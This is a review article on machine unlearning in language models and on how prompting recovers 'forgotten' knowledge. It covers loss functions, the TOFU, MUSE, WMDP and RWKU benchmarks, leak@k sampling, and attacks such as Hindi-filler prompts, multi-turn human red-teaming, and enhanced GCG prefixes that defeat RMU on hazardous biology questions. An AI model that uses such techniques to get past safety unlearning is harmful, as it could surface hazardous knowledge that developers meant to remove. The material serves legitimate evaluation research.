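# Recovering unlearned knowledge from language models by prompting, and the difficulty of locating that knowledge at scale

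## What it means to make a language model unlearn something

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. A large language model's knowledge is stored in its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts as the model learns to predict text. Engineers cannot delete a fact from the weights the way they would delete a row from a database, so most unlearning methods train the model a little further until it stops giving the unwanted answers. Prompting the model differently often brings those answers back. It is also hard to find which weights hold a piece of knowledge, or which training passages it came from, especially as models and datasets grow.

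### Why developers want models to forget

Privacy law was the first motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, for instance when they withdraw consent. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), counts this right among the main legal reasons for unlearning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather a chatbot did not answer questions about them. Copyright is another motive. The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

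Researchers later applied unlearning to hazardous knowledge. Developers normally train models to refuse harmful requests, but users get around these refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that unlearning is safer because a model that lacks the knowledge can't provide it even when jailbroken.

Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require knowledge to be actually removed, while a developer filtering harmful knowledge may only need to keep it out of the model's outputs. The suggestion about developers is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' argument that unlearning gains little over refusal training if the knowledge is still in the weights and a jailbreak can reach it.

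### Retraining as the standard

An unlearning task starts from two collections of text. The *forget set* holds examples of what the model should lose, and the *retain set* holds examples that protect what it should keep. The *base model* is the model before unlearning, and the *unlearned model* is the result. The standard of comparison is the *retrained model*, which developers train from scratch without the forget set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the goal that the unlearned model should behave as if the forget set had never been part of its training.

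Retraining would meet that goal by definition, but it is rarely practical for developers. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) calls it intractable at scale, and Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, note that it takes more computation as the dataset and network grow. It also requires the full original training set, and may have to be repeated as new deletion requests arrive. In an example from *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the law allows 30 days for each request, and Bob asks for deletion 31 days after Alice, so the developer would have to retrain twice.

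A retrained model still scores above zero on questions about the forget set, because it can guess and can phrase an answer in the expected way. Maini and colleagues measured this with ROUGE, a score for the overlap of words between two texts. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about invented authors before it had seen any text about them, and 0.98 after training on them. An unlearned model that scores far below 0.36 differs from any model that never saw the data, so its low score doesn't show that it has forgotten especially well.

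### Suppression and erasure

One of those invented authors is Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn her and then asks it which genre she writes in. The model answers "romance" or "I don't know". Two quite different states of the weights would produce either reply.

Under *suppression*, the weights still link Montenegro to historical fiction, but the model doesn't reveal the link when asked ordinary questions. Rewording the question or asking it in another language may get the right answer. Under *erasure*, the link is gone and no prompt can recover it, though the model could still guess correctly.

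A single prompt that draws out the fact shows that it was suppressed rather than erased, provided the prompt did not give the answer away, but no number of failed prompts can prove erasure, since the next one might work. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) accordingly holds that, for safety purposes, unlearning has failed if at least one method recovers substantial accuracy without teaching the model the material again. There may also be states between suppression and erasure. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes a level at which the knowledge has weakened inside the model without vanishing, so an attacker may recover part of it.

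The aim of an unlearning method is weak evidence of whether it removes knowledge or only suppresses it. Ren and colleagues sort methods by which of the two they aim to do, but warn that no theory guarantees removal even for the methods that aim for it.

### How the standard methods work

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, state the general problem as a balance between a forget loss $\ell_f$ on the forget set $D_f$ and a retain loss $\ell_r$ on the retain set $D_r$:

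$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Most of the methods differ in the forget loss.

**Gradient ascent** minimizes the forget loss $\ell_f = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with no retain term ($\lambda = 0$), so each step makes the correct answer less likely. **Gradient difference** adds the retain term to the same forget loss. In both methods, the forget loss goes to minus infinity as the probability of the answer approaches zero, and its gradient does not shrink once the answer is gone. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero and it produces gibberish.

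**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is their remedy. It borrows from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones, here the forget set. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

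This cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight,

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the answer becomes unlikely. In a simple logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and only with its logarithm under NPO. As $\beta$ goes to 0, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

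The brake can be quite gentle. At $\beta = 0.1$, which Lee and colleagues use, $w$ is still about 0.67 after the answer's probability has fallen a thousandfold, and reaches 0.002 only after a fall by a factor of $10^{30}$. Such a large fall is plausible because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (words or pieces of words).

**SimNPO**, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the base model. Their complaint is that NPO pushes every answer away from wherever the base model started, whether or not that answer needed much pushing, and so spends effort on easy examples while hard ones stay under-forgotten. SimNPO divides by the answer's length $|y|$ instead:

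$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin, normally 0. Early in unlearning, the loss gives more weight to short answers, on which NPO did worse.

**Training on "I don't know"** involves no reversed loss. Maini and colleagues pair each forget-set question with one of 100 phrasings of "I do not know the answer" and minimize

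$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idk}} = L(D_r) + L(D_f^{\text{idk}})$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss averaged over a set. The true answer appears nowhere in the forget half of this formula. Training raises the probability of one reply to one form of question, and whatever happens to the underlying fact happens as a side effect. Zhang and colleagues found that such models also tend to profess ignorance about common knowledge.

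**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)**, the method that *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced, works on the model's activations, the internal vectors that each layer computes from a prompt. Dang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\|h_\theta^{(l)}(x)-h_{\text{ref}}^{(l)}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

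where $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$, averaged over the prompt's tokens, and the subscript marks the model being changed or the frozen base model. The vector $u$ has a random direction that stays fixed throughout, $c$ sets its length, and $\alpha$ weights the retain term. Text on the forbidden subject thus produces something close to noise at layer $l$, while other text should pass through as before. The later layers then have little to work with, and Dang and colleagues show by a theoretical argument why the model becomes unsure of its next token and gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

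### The benchmarks

Four test collections recur in the experiments on recovery.

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, contains 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers first fine-tune a model on every author (train it briefly on extra material), then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since the authors do not exist, the experimenters control the only source of the knowledge. Producing a retrained model also takes little compute, because they only have to fine-tune a fresh copy on the remaining authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's de facto testbed.

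Its main measure starts from a *truth ratio*. For a question $q$, let $\tilde a$ be a paraphrase of the correct answer and $A$ a set of five similar but false answers. Then

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A low ratio means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of whether the unlearned and retrained models' ratios could come from the same distribution. Researchers treat values above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. With 10 authors to forget, Fan and colleagues report about $2\times10^{-9}$ for gradient ascent, 0.79 for NPO and 0.99 for SimNPO. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference on these questions, which doesn't show that the two models are the same.

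MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter books. Lee and colleagues set six criteria. Three concern the data's owner, who wants the model not to recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three concern the developer, who wants the model to stay useful and to handle large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. A model can also fail the privacy criterion by forgetting too much, because abnormally bad predictions on a passage reveal that it was singled out. On the news questions, Fan and colleagues report a ROUGE-based knowledge score of 62.9 for the base model and 33.3 for the retrained one. NPO lowers the score to 56.9 and SimNPO to 44.8. Gradient ascent reduces both this score and the retain-set score to 0.

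WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has a published count of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The experts who wrote them chose material adjacent to hazardous knowledge and removed sensitive items. Each question has four options, so the target for unlearning is the 25% expected from blind guessing, rather than the performance of a retrained model. Łucki and colleagues found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general exam across 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. A WMDP score near chance could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the subject of the question disrupts its activations, as RMU trains it to do.

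RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) targets 200 famous people from Wikipedia, whom models know about from ordinary training. *RWKU* (2024) supplies 13,131 questions about them: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank questions, 2,879 direct questions, and 6,984 adversarial prompts, more than half the total, written to draw out what the model was meant to unlearn. Another 11,379 questions cover neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep. According to *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), a good result is a low ROUGE score on the target questions and a high one on the neighbouring questions.

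Most of the results above come from small models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still runs its WMDP experiments on Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, which are far smaller than current commercial systems.

### What an attacker may have

Whether an unlearned fact counts as out of reach depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with *black-box* access sees only the model's outputs. If the output is only text, they can reword a question, add context, or ask it many times and collect the replies. Some services also return the probabilities behind the text, which can reveal an answer that the model never writes. Łucki and colleagues use these probabilities to score WMDP, taking the most probable of the four answer letters, so a refusal does not hide that the model ranks the right letter highest.

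*White-box* access means having the model's weights. An attacker with the weights can compute how each token of a prompt affects the output and use this to search for a better prompt automatically. They can also read or alter activations, or fine-tune the model on a little data and see how fast the knowledge returns, a test called relearning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. A company that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning as a service gives its customers an intermediate level of access.

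Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that their white-box attacks go beyond what RMU was designed to resist. The attacks are still informative because they test whether the knowledge remains in the model. A developer who serves a model only through a chat window might reasonably care more about what a user can extract by prompting.

### How the two problems connect

None of the loss functions above contains a term for where the target knowledge is stored. Gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training change whichever weights improve the loss on the listed examples. Those weights might hold the fact, or they might respond to a familiar form of question. With RMU, the developer picks the layer in advance. Dang and colleagues find that RMU works less well in middle and later layers, but they attribute this to the size of the activation vectors there, which can exceed the constant $c$, rather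 than to where the knowledge is stored.

This suggests the hypothesis that if an update doesn't change the weights that store a fact, the fact may still be recoverable with another prompt. If so, updates to those weights should resist recovery better than equally strong updates elsewhere. The hypothesis could well be wrong. A fact may have no compact location, or the model may store several copies and an update may remove only one. An update might also block every prompt that leads to the fact while leaving the fact intact. In that case, locating the fact would matter for preventing relearning but hardly at all for preventing recovery by prompting.

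The same worry applies to the training data. Maini and colleagues separate finding what to put in the forget set from unlearning it, and TOFU tests only the unlearning, because it provides the complete forget set. Real requests do not come with one. If the developer lists three documents about a person but a fourth contains the same facts, even a model retrained without the three could still answer questions about that person.

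## Tests with reworded questions and repeated sampling

The simplest tests of an unlearned model use only its text output. A tester rewords a question about a fact the model was supposed to lose, or asks the same question many times. Both approaches have recovered such facts. The results vary a lot between unlearning methods, and a model could have guessed some of the "recovered" facts.

### Rewording questions on hazardous subjects

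In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on the biology questions from WMDP, using models from three families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They asked the questions in about ten forms. Some turned the question into a poem or a conversation, some translated it or removed its technical terms, and some put irrelevant text in English, Latin or Hindi before it. An answer counted as correct only if the first token of the model's reply was the right letter. Any reply that did not begin with one of the four answer letters received the chance score of 25%.

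Most of the methods resisted rewording. RMU's score hardly changed under any rewording, and RMU models kept most of their general ability. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) also resisted rewording, but TAR models scored lower than their base models on a short version of MMLU, so part of their resistance may come from being weaker models.

The exception was ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which lowered the accuracy of the base model, Zephyr-7B, from 66.5% to about 30%. Putting Hindi filler in front of the questions raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, which restored nearly four-fifths of the base model's margin over chance. The filler has nothing to do with biology and can't have supplied the answers, so ELM had suppressed much of the knowledge rather than erased it.

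If Jang and colleagues had left Hindi filler off their list, ELM would have looked about as robust as RMU. RMU might likewise fail on a prompt that nobody thought to include, and an older experiment suggests that it does. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) applied RMU to Llama-3-8B and gave the model to experienced red-teamers, people who try to break a model's safeguards. The red-teamers spent a total of 240 hours on 43 WMDP biology questions, rewritten to need free-form answers, and the researchers graded the results by hand.

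The red-teamers succeeded on 11 more of the 43 questions than six automated attacks combined (25.6 percentage points), and on 17 more than the best single attack (39.6 points). About 86% of the successes took more than one conversational turn. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity, so it is less likely that they fed the answers to the model.

The two RMU results come from different models and question formats, so they don't strictly conflict. But a fixed list of prompts can't adjust to a model's replies the way a person can, so RMU's good results against the list are weak evidence about how much knowledge a persistent user could extract from a model trained with RMU.

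### Asking around the fact

A tester can also ask about related facts and see whether the model reveals the unlearned one. Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025) did this in *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack* with the fact that Harry Potter went to school at Hogwarts. They had a second model, which still knew the fact, explain it step by step; the unlearned models did none of this reasoning. They turned each step into questions, filtered these by hand, and put the resulting 100 questions to the unlearned models.

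According to the abstract, 62.5% of the prompts retrieved Harry Potter facts from a Llama model unlearned with WHP ("Who's Harry Potter"). In the detailed results, that figure is for a different method, Opt-Out, and only for the 40 "direct" prompts. Over all 100 prompts, the Llama model leaked on 43 after Opt-Out and on 34 after WHP. UnStar was the most resistant method, and a Mistral model leaked on 13 prompts after it.

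The direct prompts provide the most convincing evidence because none of them contains the word "Hogwarts", so a model that produces the name must have it in its weights. When Sinha and colleagues asked the Opt-Out model which subjects Harry took in his first year, it generated a denial that it had access to such information, followed by the names of several of his classes at Hogwarts. When asked for the name of the school, the WHP model generated a statement that it had no information on a school called "Hogwarts".

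The other 60 prompts are much weaker evidence. All 40 of the "implied" prompts and 13 of the 20 "indirect" ones already contain "Hogwarts", so a model can appear to leak knowledge just by repeating part of the question. The scoring also gives RMU a failure rate of 100%, although its sample reply is a gibberish list of frogs and birds, which is a defect in an unlearned model but not leakage.

Leaving the target's name out of the prompt is a harder test, because a method that only blocks the name will fail it. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, ran such tests on their own method, ERUF. For each person to be forgotten, ERUF finds a direction in the model's activations that separates prompts about that person from prompts about others. It damps the activations along that direction, then trains a small set of add-on weights to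 reproduce the resulting behaviour.

The test covered 11 famous musicians with nine kinds of question, including some that gave only an alias or a description. On Llama-3.1-8B, ERUF cut the recovery rate from 63.9% to 20.2%. The rate was 54.4% after Opt-Out and between 70% and 75% after SimNPO, ReGLU and LUNAR, higher than for the base model.

| Kind of question | Recovery before ERUF | Recovery after ERUF |
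|---|---|---|
| Alias only | 88.9% | 22.5% |
| Multilingual | 84.5% | 32.8% |
| Clues about relationships | 79.0% | 15.5% |
| Direct request for a profile | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Pressure to follow instructions | 69.7% | 34.1% |
| Description only | 69.7% | 21.3% |
| Multi-turn style | 41.9% | 23.5% |
| Name masked | 40.0% | 21.7% |
| Mixed query | 39.8% | 5.0% |

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that ERUF reduces recovery without eliminating it. The remaining 20% is hard to interpret because nobody has a Llama model trained without text about Taylor Swift to compare against, and a model could guess some of the facts in the dataset, such as that she is a singer. Part of the improvement may also come from ERUF suppressing too much, since in separate tests it suppressed answers about other musicians that it was supposed to leave alone.

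### Invented authors, in English and in translation

TOFU's authors are invented, so a model should not know about them from ordinary training. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on all 200 authors, then made it unlearn two of them using NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The unlearning worked by the usual measure, with forget quality between 0.77 and 0.999.

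They then asked each model the 40 questions about the two authors in eight adversarial styles, such as role play. When a prompt failed, a second model rewrote it and tried again, a procedure taken from REBEL, an automatic search method that uses repeated sampling as a baseline. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for leakage, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The attack success rate was 72.8% for NPO, 74.7% for SimNPO, 75.3% for AltPO and 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the base model, so unlearning had very little effect on this measure.

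The reliability of these numbers depends on the judge. One of the researchers labelled ten replies by hand without seeing the judge's scores, and the labels matched the judge's on seven. In one mismatch, a reply described the parents of the fictional author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as an architect and a journalist. In TOFU they are a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the reply 0.739. In another, a correct reply scored 0.190, just below the threshold. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but two of the seven replies that the judge counted as leaks contained nothing correct, so the success rates could be considerably too high.

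Some of the leaks are beyond doubt. The AltPO model reproduced word for word the reference answer about the themes of another author, Nikolai Abilov. Other leaks are weaker evidence that a model retained the knowledge. Gupta and colleagues' main example is a SimNPO model correctly stating that Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his name. They report no attack success rate for a retrained model, so it is unknown how many of the leaks they counted were guesses.

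They also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without adversarial framing. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) leaked the unlearned knowledge. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

Translation may be a stronger attack than these results suggest. A multilingual reply counted as a leak if its ROUGE overlap with the reference answer exceeded 0.3, which is a different rule from the judge's. If the reference was TOFU's English answer, a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with it. The base model also has no multilingual score, and a small model fine-tuned on English biographies may never have been able to answer questions about them in Hindi. In the tests by Mahmood and colleagues, the base model did know the facts in other languages, and multilingual questions were among the most effective.

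### Why a single answer can mislead

Most of these tests evaluate a model on one reply to each prompt. At each step of generating a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. *Greedy decoding*, the usual choice in unlearning benchmarks, always picks the most probable token.

Suppose an unlearned model is asked which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, and it gives "romance" a probability of 60% and "historical" 5%. Under greedy decoding, it will answer "romance" every time. Deployed chatbots usually sample tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so "historical" would come up in about one reply in 20.

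The main obstacle to recovering an answer can be getting the model to start it. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 replies to a question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, and two gave the correct price, £45.50. In those two replies, the model assigned an average probability of 0.18 to the digit 4 after the pound sign, 0.64 to the next digit and 0.86 to the last.

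Two settings control how varied the sampling is. Raising the *temperature* makes the probabilities more even, while *top-p* limits the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Top-p had the larger effect in Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests. With $p=0.2$, leakage on TOFU stayed almost flat even at a temperature of 1, because unlikely tokens were excluded. A company could therefore reduce leakage by fixing a low top-p for its service, but anyone running an open-weight model can choose their own settings.

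### Measuring the worst of k samples

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a measure called leak@k. A tester draws $k$ replies to the same question, and a scoring rule gives each one a leakage score $S_j$ between 0 and 1. Leak@k is the expected value of the highest score:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

If the scoring rule only says yes or no, this is the probability that at least one of the $k$ replies leaks. The tester could estimate it by drawing $k$ replies once and recording the maximum. That is correct on average, but very noisy. A better way is to draw a larger number $n$ of replies, say 200, and average over every possible group of $k$ among them. If $c$ of the $n$ replies leak, the share of groups that contain at least one leak is

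$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction in the formula is the share of groups of $k$ replies that contain no leak. If 4 of 200 replies leak, a single reply has a 2% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is $1-\binom{196}{10}/\binom{200}{10}$, or about 19%, for $k=10$, and about 94% for $k=100$.

The average over groups is unbiased because each group of $k$ replies has the same distribution as a fresh draw of $k$ replies. A shortcut is to put the observed rate of 2% into $1-(1-0.02)^k$, which gives 87% for $k=100$. This estimate is too low on average because the observed rate is uncertain and the formula is concave.

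Scores such as ROUGE take many values, so the estimator has to handle more than yes and no. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$, and $s_{(0)}=0$, it becomes

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_{(j)}-s_{(j-1)}\big)\left(1-\frac{\binom{j-1}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right)$$

Each term is the difference between two consecutive scores multiplied by the probability that a random group of $k$ replies contains at least one that reaches the higher score.

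Averaging over all samples would hide most of the extra leakage that repeated sampling reveals. For NPO on TOFU, 19.0% of answers leaked under greedy decoding and 20.5% under sampling. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, but questions that had leaked did so in only 62.4%, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. An attacker who can ask repeatedly benefits from the new leaks and loses little from the lower rate on the other questions.

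### Results by benchmark

Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 replies per question on three benchmarks. For TOFU, they used Llama-3.2-1B and the 400 questions about 20 authors the model was meant to forget. They scored replies with an entailment classifier, a model that decides whether a reply implies the correct answer. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, would have been misleading here. It gives a score of 0.8 to the false statement that Carmen Montenegro writes fantasy, because the statement repeats most of the reference sentence. For MUSE, they used Llama-2-7B and 100 questions on BBC news, and kept ROUGE because the correct answers are short keywords.

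The table shows leak@k at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are newer unlearning methods, and RULE is the defence that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose.

| Model | TOFU, k=1 | TOFU, k=128 | MUSE, k=1 | MUSE, k=128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.622 | – | – |
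| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 | – | – |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.15 | 0.68 |

Ranking methods by a single sample can also put them in the wrong order. LoUK leaks less than half as much as BLUR-NPO at $k=1$, but it leaks more than BLUR-NPO at $k=128$.

On WMDP's biology questions, the Zephyr-7B model unlearned with RMU leaked more as the number of samples grew, as long as temperature and top-p were high. Multiple-choice accuracy is poor evidence for this, because a model picking letters at random would choose the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. Free-form answers scored by a judge model are stronger evidence, and they showed the same trend. The model unlearned with NPO showed no leakage at any number of samples, but only because NPO had damaged it so badly that it wrote gibberish.

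LUNAR, which redirects activations so that the model says it doesn't know the answer, shows the same weakness. After LUNAR was used to make Llama-2-7B unlearn a set of invented legal contracts, one sample per question recovered about 5% of the answers and 16 samples recovered about 30%. If every answer had the same 5% chance of leaking per sample, 16 samples would have recovered 56%, so some answers must be much more likely to leak than others.

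### What a model that never saw the fact would say

One MUSE question asks which bus will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the correct answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, none of the models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO or BLUR-NPO gave this answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues then took the worst of 64 samples from each model, and all three of those samples contained "669". Taken alone, this looks like proof that none of the methods had removed the fact.

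But the retrained model, whose training had left out the article, also produced 669. It probably guessed the number, since a bus replacing the 666 is likely to have a similar one and the model had 64 attempts. In the worst of 128 samples, retrained models also gave the correct figures for the jobs Vodafone planned to cut (11,000) and the data hackers took from a Russian weapons maker (100 gigabytes). Names are harder to guess. When asked to name an invented author born in Tel Aviv, the retrained model answered "Amos Golan" in the worst of 128 samples, whereas the NPO model produced the correct "Moshe Ben-David", which is much better evidence that the NPO model still held the fact.

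Taking the maximum score over many samples also picks up scoring errors along with the model's leaks. If a classifier wrongly marks 1% of incorrect replies as correct, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 128 incorrect replies is 72%.

Guessing and scoring errors also raise the retrained model's score, so it is the right comparison. On TOFU, the retrained model reaches 0.622 at $k=128$. NPO reaches 0.745, and describing that as "75% leakage" overstates the leakage, but the 12-point excess over the retrained model is real. With one sample, NPO is about a third of the way from the retrained model to the base model, and with 128 samples it is nearly halfway. Gradient difference is about four-fifths of the way to the base model, so it has removed little. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model, and their leak@k scores give no sign that they kept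 any of the knowledge, although individual facts may have survived.

Researchers can make this comparison only when they can train a model without the facts. The tests with WMDP and with questions about Harry Potter and the musicians lack it, so their recovery rates are best read as upper limits on what the models retained.

### RULE

Ordinary unlearning trains against a fixed list of answers. The model learns to avoid those sentences but may keep a paraphrase within reach of sampling. RULE (Robust Unlearning under LEak@k) adds the model's own leaks to the list. It begins with some epochs of an ordinary method such as gradient difference or NPO, and then repeats three steps:

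1. Sample several answers to each question in the forget set.
2. Score them against the correct answer, and add those above a threshold to the forget set.
3. Train on the enlarged forget set, together with a retain set enlarged in a similar way.

On TOFU, RULE with gradient difference had leakage of only 0.041 after 128 samples and scored slightly higher on the retain set than the base model (0.397 against 0.369). On MUSE, leakage for RULE with NPO still reached 0.68 after 128 samples, and the retain score fell from 0.32 to 0.20.

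The TOFU result is impressive, but RULE trains on the same 400 questions used in the test. The result shows that repeating a known question no longer recovers the answer, but not whether a reworded one would. The score of 0.041 is also far below the retrained model's 0.622. A developer may want that for hazardous knowledge, but it is less clearly a success for a privacy request, because a model can fail MUSE's privacy criterion by forgetting too much.

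## Tests with prompts found by automatic search

Experienced red-teamers recovered much more unlearned knowledge from an RMU model than fixed prompts did, because they could react to its replies. But they needed 240 hours for 43 questions. A program can make similar adjustments faster. It tries a prompt, measures how close the model came to the unlearned answer, changes the prompt and tries again.

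Attackers with white-box access can use gradients to choose better prompt tokens, or they can adjust the model's input vectors directly. Attackers with black-box access can have a second language model rewrite the prompt. Most of these searches use the correct answer to measure progress, so they can end up putting the answer into the prompt. A high success rate is much stronger evidence that the unlearned model kept the knowledge if the experiment ruled this out.

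### Searching over tokens with gradients

Suppose an attacker adds a string of tokens $q$ to a question $x$ and wants the model to give the answer $y$, whose tokens are $y_1,\dots,y_H$. The obvious objective is to make that answer as probable as possible:

$$\min_q\; -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,q,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can't improve them through small continuous changes. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard search method from jailbreak research, instead uses gradients only to shortlist replacements. It represents each token of $q$ as a vector with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to this vector. The most negative entries mark the replacement tokens that should lower the loss most. This is only a linear estimate, so GCG then runs the model on a batch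 of candidates, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats.

GCG failed against RMU in the original experiments, and Dang and colleagues explain why. RMU pushes the activations at layer $l$ towards the same vector $cu$ for any text on the forbidden subject. If the training works well, $h^{(l)}(x)=cu+\epsilon$ with a very small error $\epsilon$. Write $g$ for the layers after $l$, $\mathcal{J}$ for the attacker's loss and $e_i$ for the vector that represents the $i$-th token. The gradient that GCG needs is then

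$$\nabla_{e_i}\,\mathcal{J}\big(g(h^{(l)}(x))\big)\approx\nabla_{e_i}\,\mathcal{J}\big(g(cu+\epsilon)\big)\approx 0$$

because $c$ and $u$ are constants that do not depend on the prompt. Swapping one token for another hardly changes what the later layers receive, so the gradient doesn't indicate which swap would help.

Dang and colleagues conclude that RMU models are robust against such attacks, but their derivation covers only how little the loss changes near a prompt that already triggers the noise. A quite different prompt might never trigger it, and a flat gradient would only make that prompt hard to find.

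### Enhanced GCG

Łucki and colleagues found such prompts with a search they call enhanced GCG, which changes where the attack string goes and what the search optimises.

GCG normally puts its string after the question. A language model processes text from left to right, so a suffix cannot affect the activations on the question, where RMU's noise has already appeared. Enhanced GCG puts the string before the question, where it can stop the model from treating the question as hazardous.

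The new objective compares the unlearned model with the base model, Zephyr-7B, while both read the same prefix and the same text after it. With $h^{(l)}(t_i)$ for the activation at layer $l$ on token $t_i$, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\frac{1}{n\,|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|h_\theta^{(l)}(t_i)-h_{\text{ref}}^{(l)}(t_i)\big\|_2^2$$

For RMU, $L$ consists of layers 5, 6 and 7, which RMU had changed. The loss covers the question as well as the reply, and early tokens count up to twice as much as late ones, because the noise persists once it starts. A prefix that keeps the activations normal for a few more tokens now scores better, even if the final answer is still wrong. The search also finds a prefix that works on an easier prompt first, then starts from that prefix on a harder one.

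Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefixes on six WMDP questions that the base model had answered correctly but the unlearned model had not. They then used the prefixes on all 1,273 biology questions. They also attacked a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) to refuse hazardous questions, as an example of ordinary safety training.

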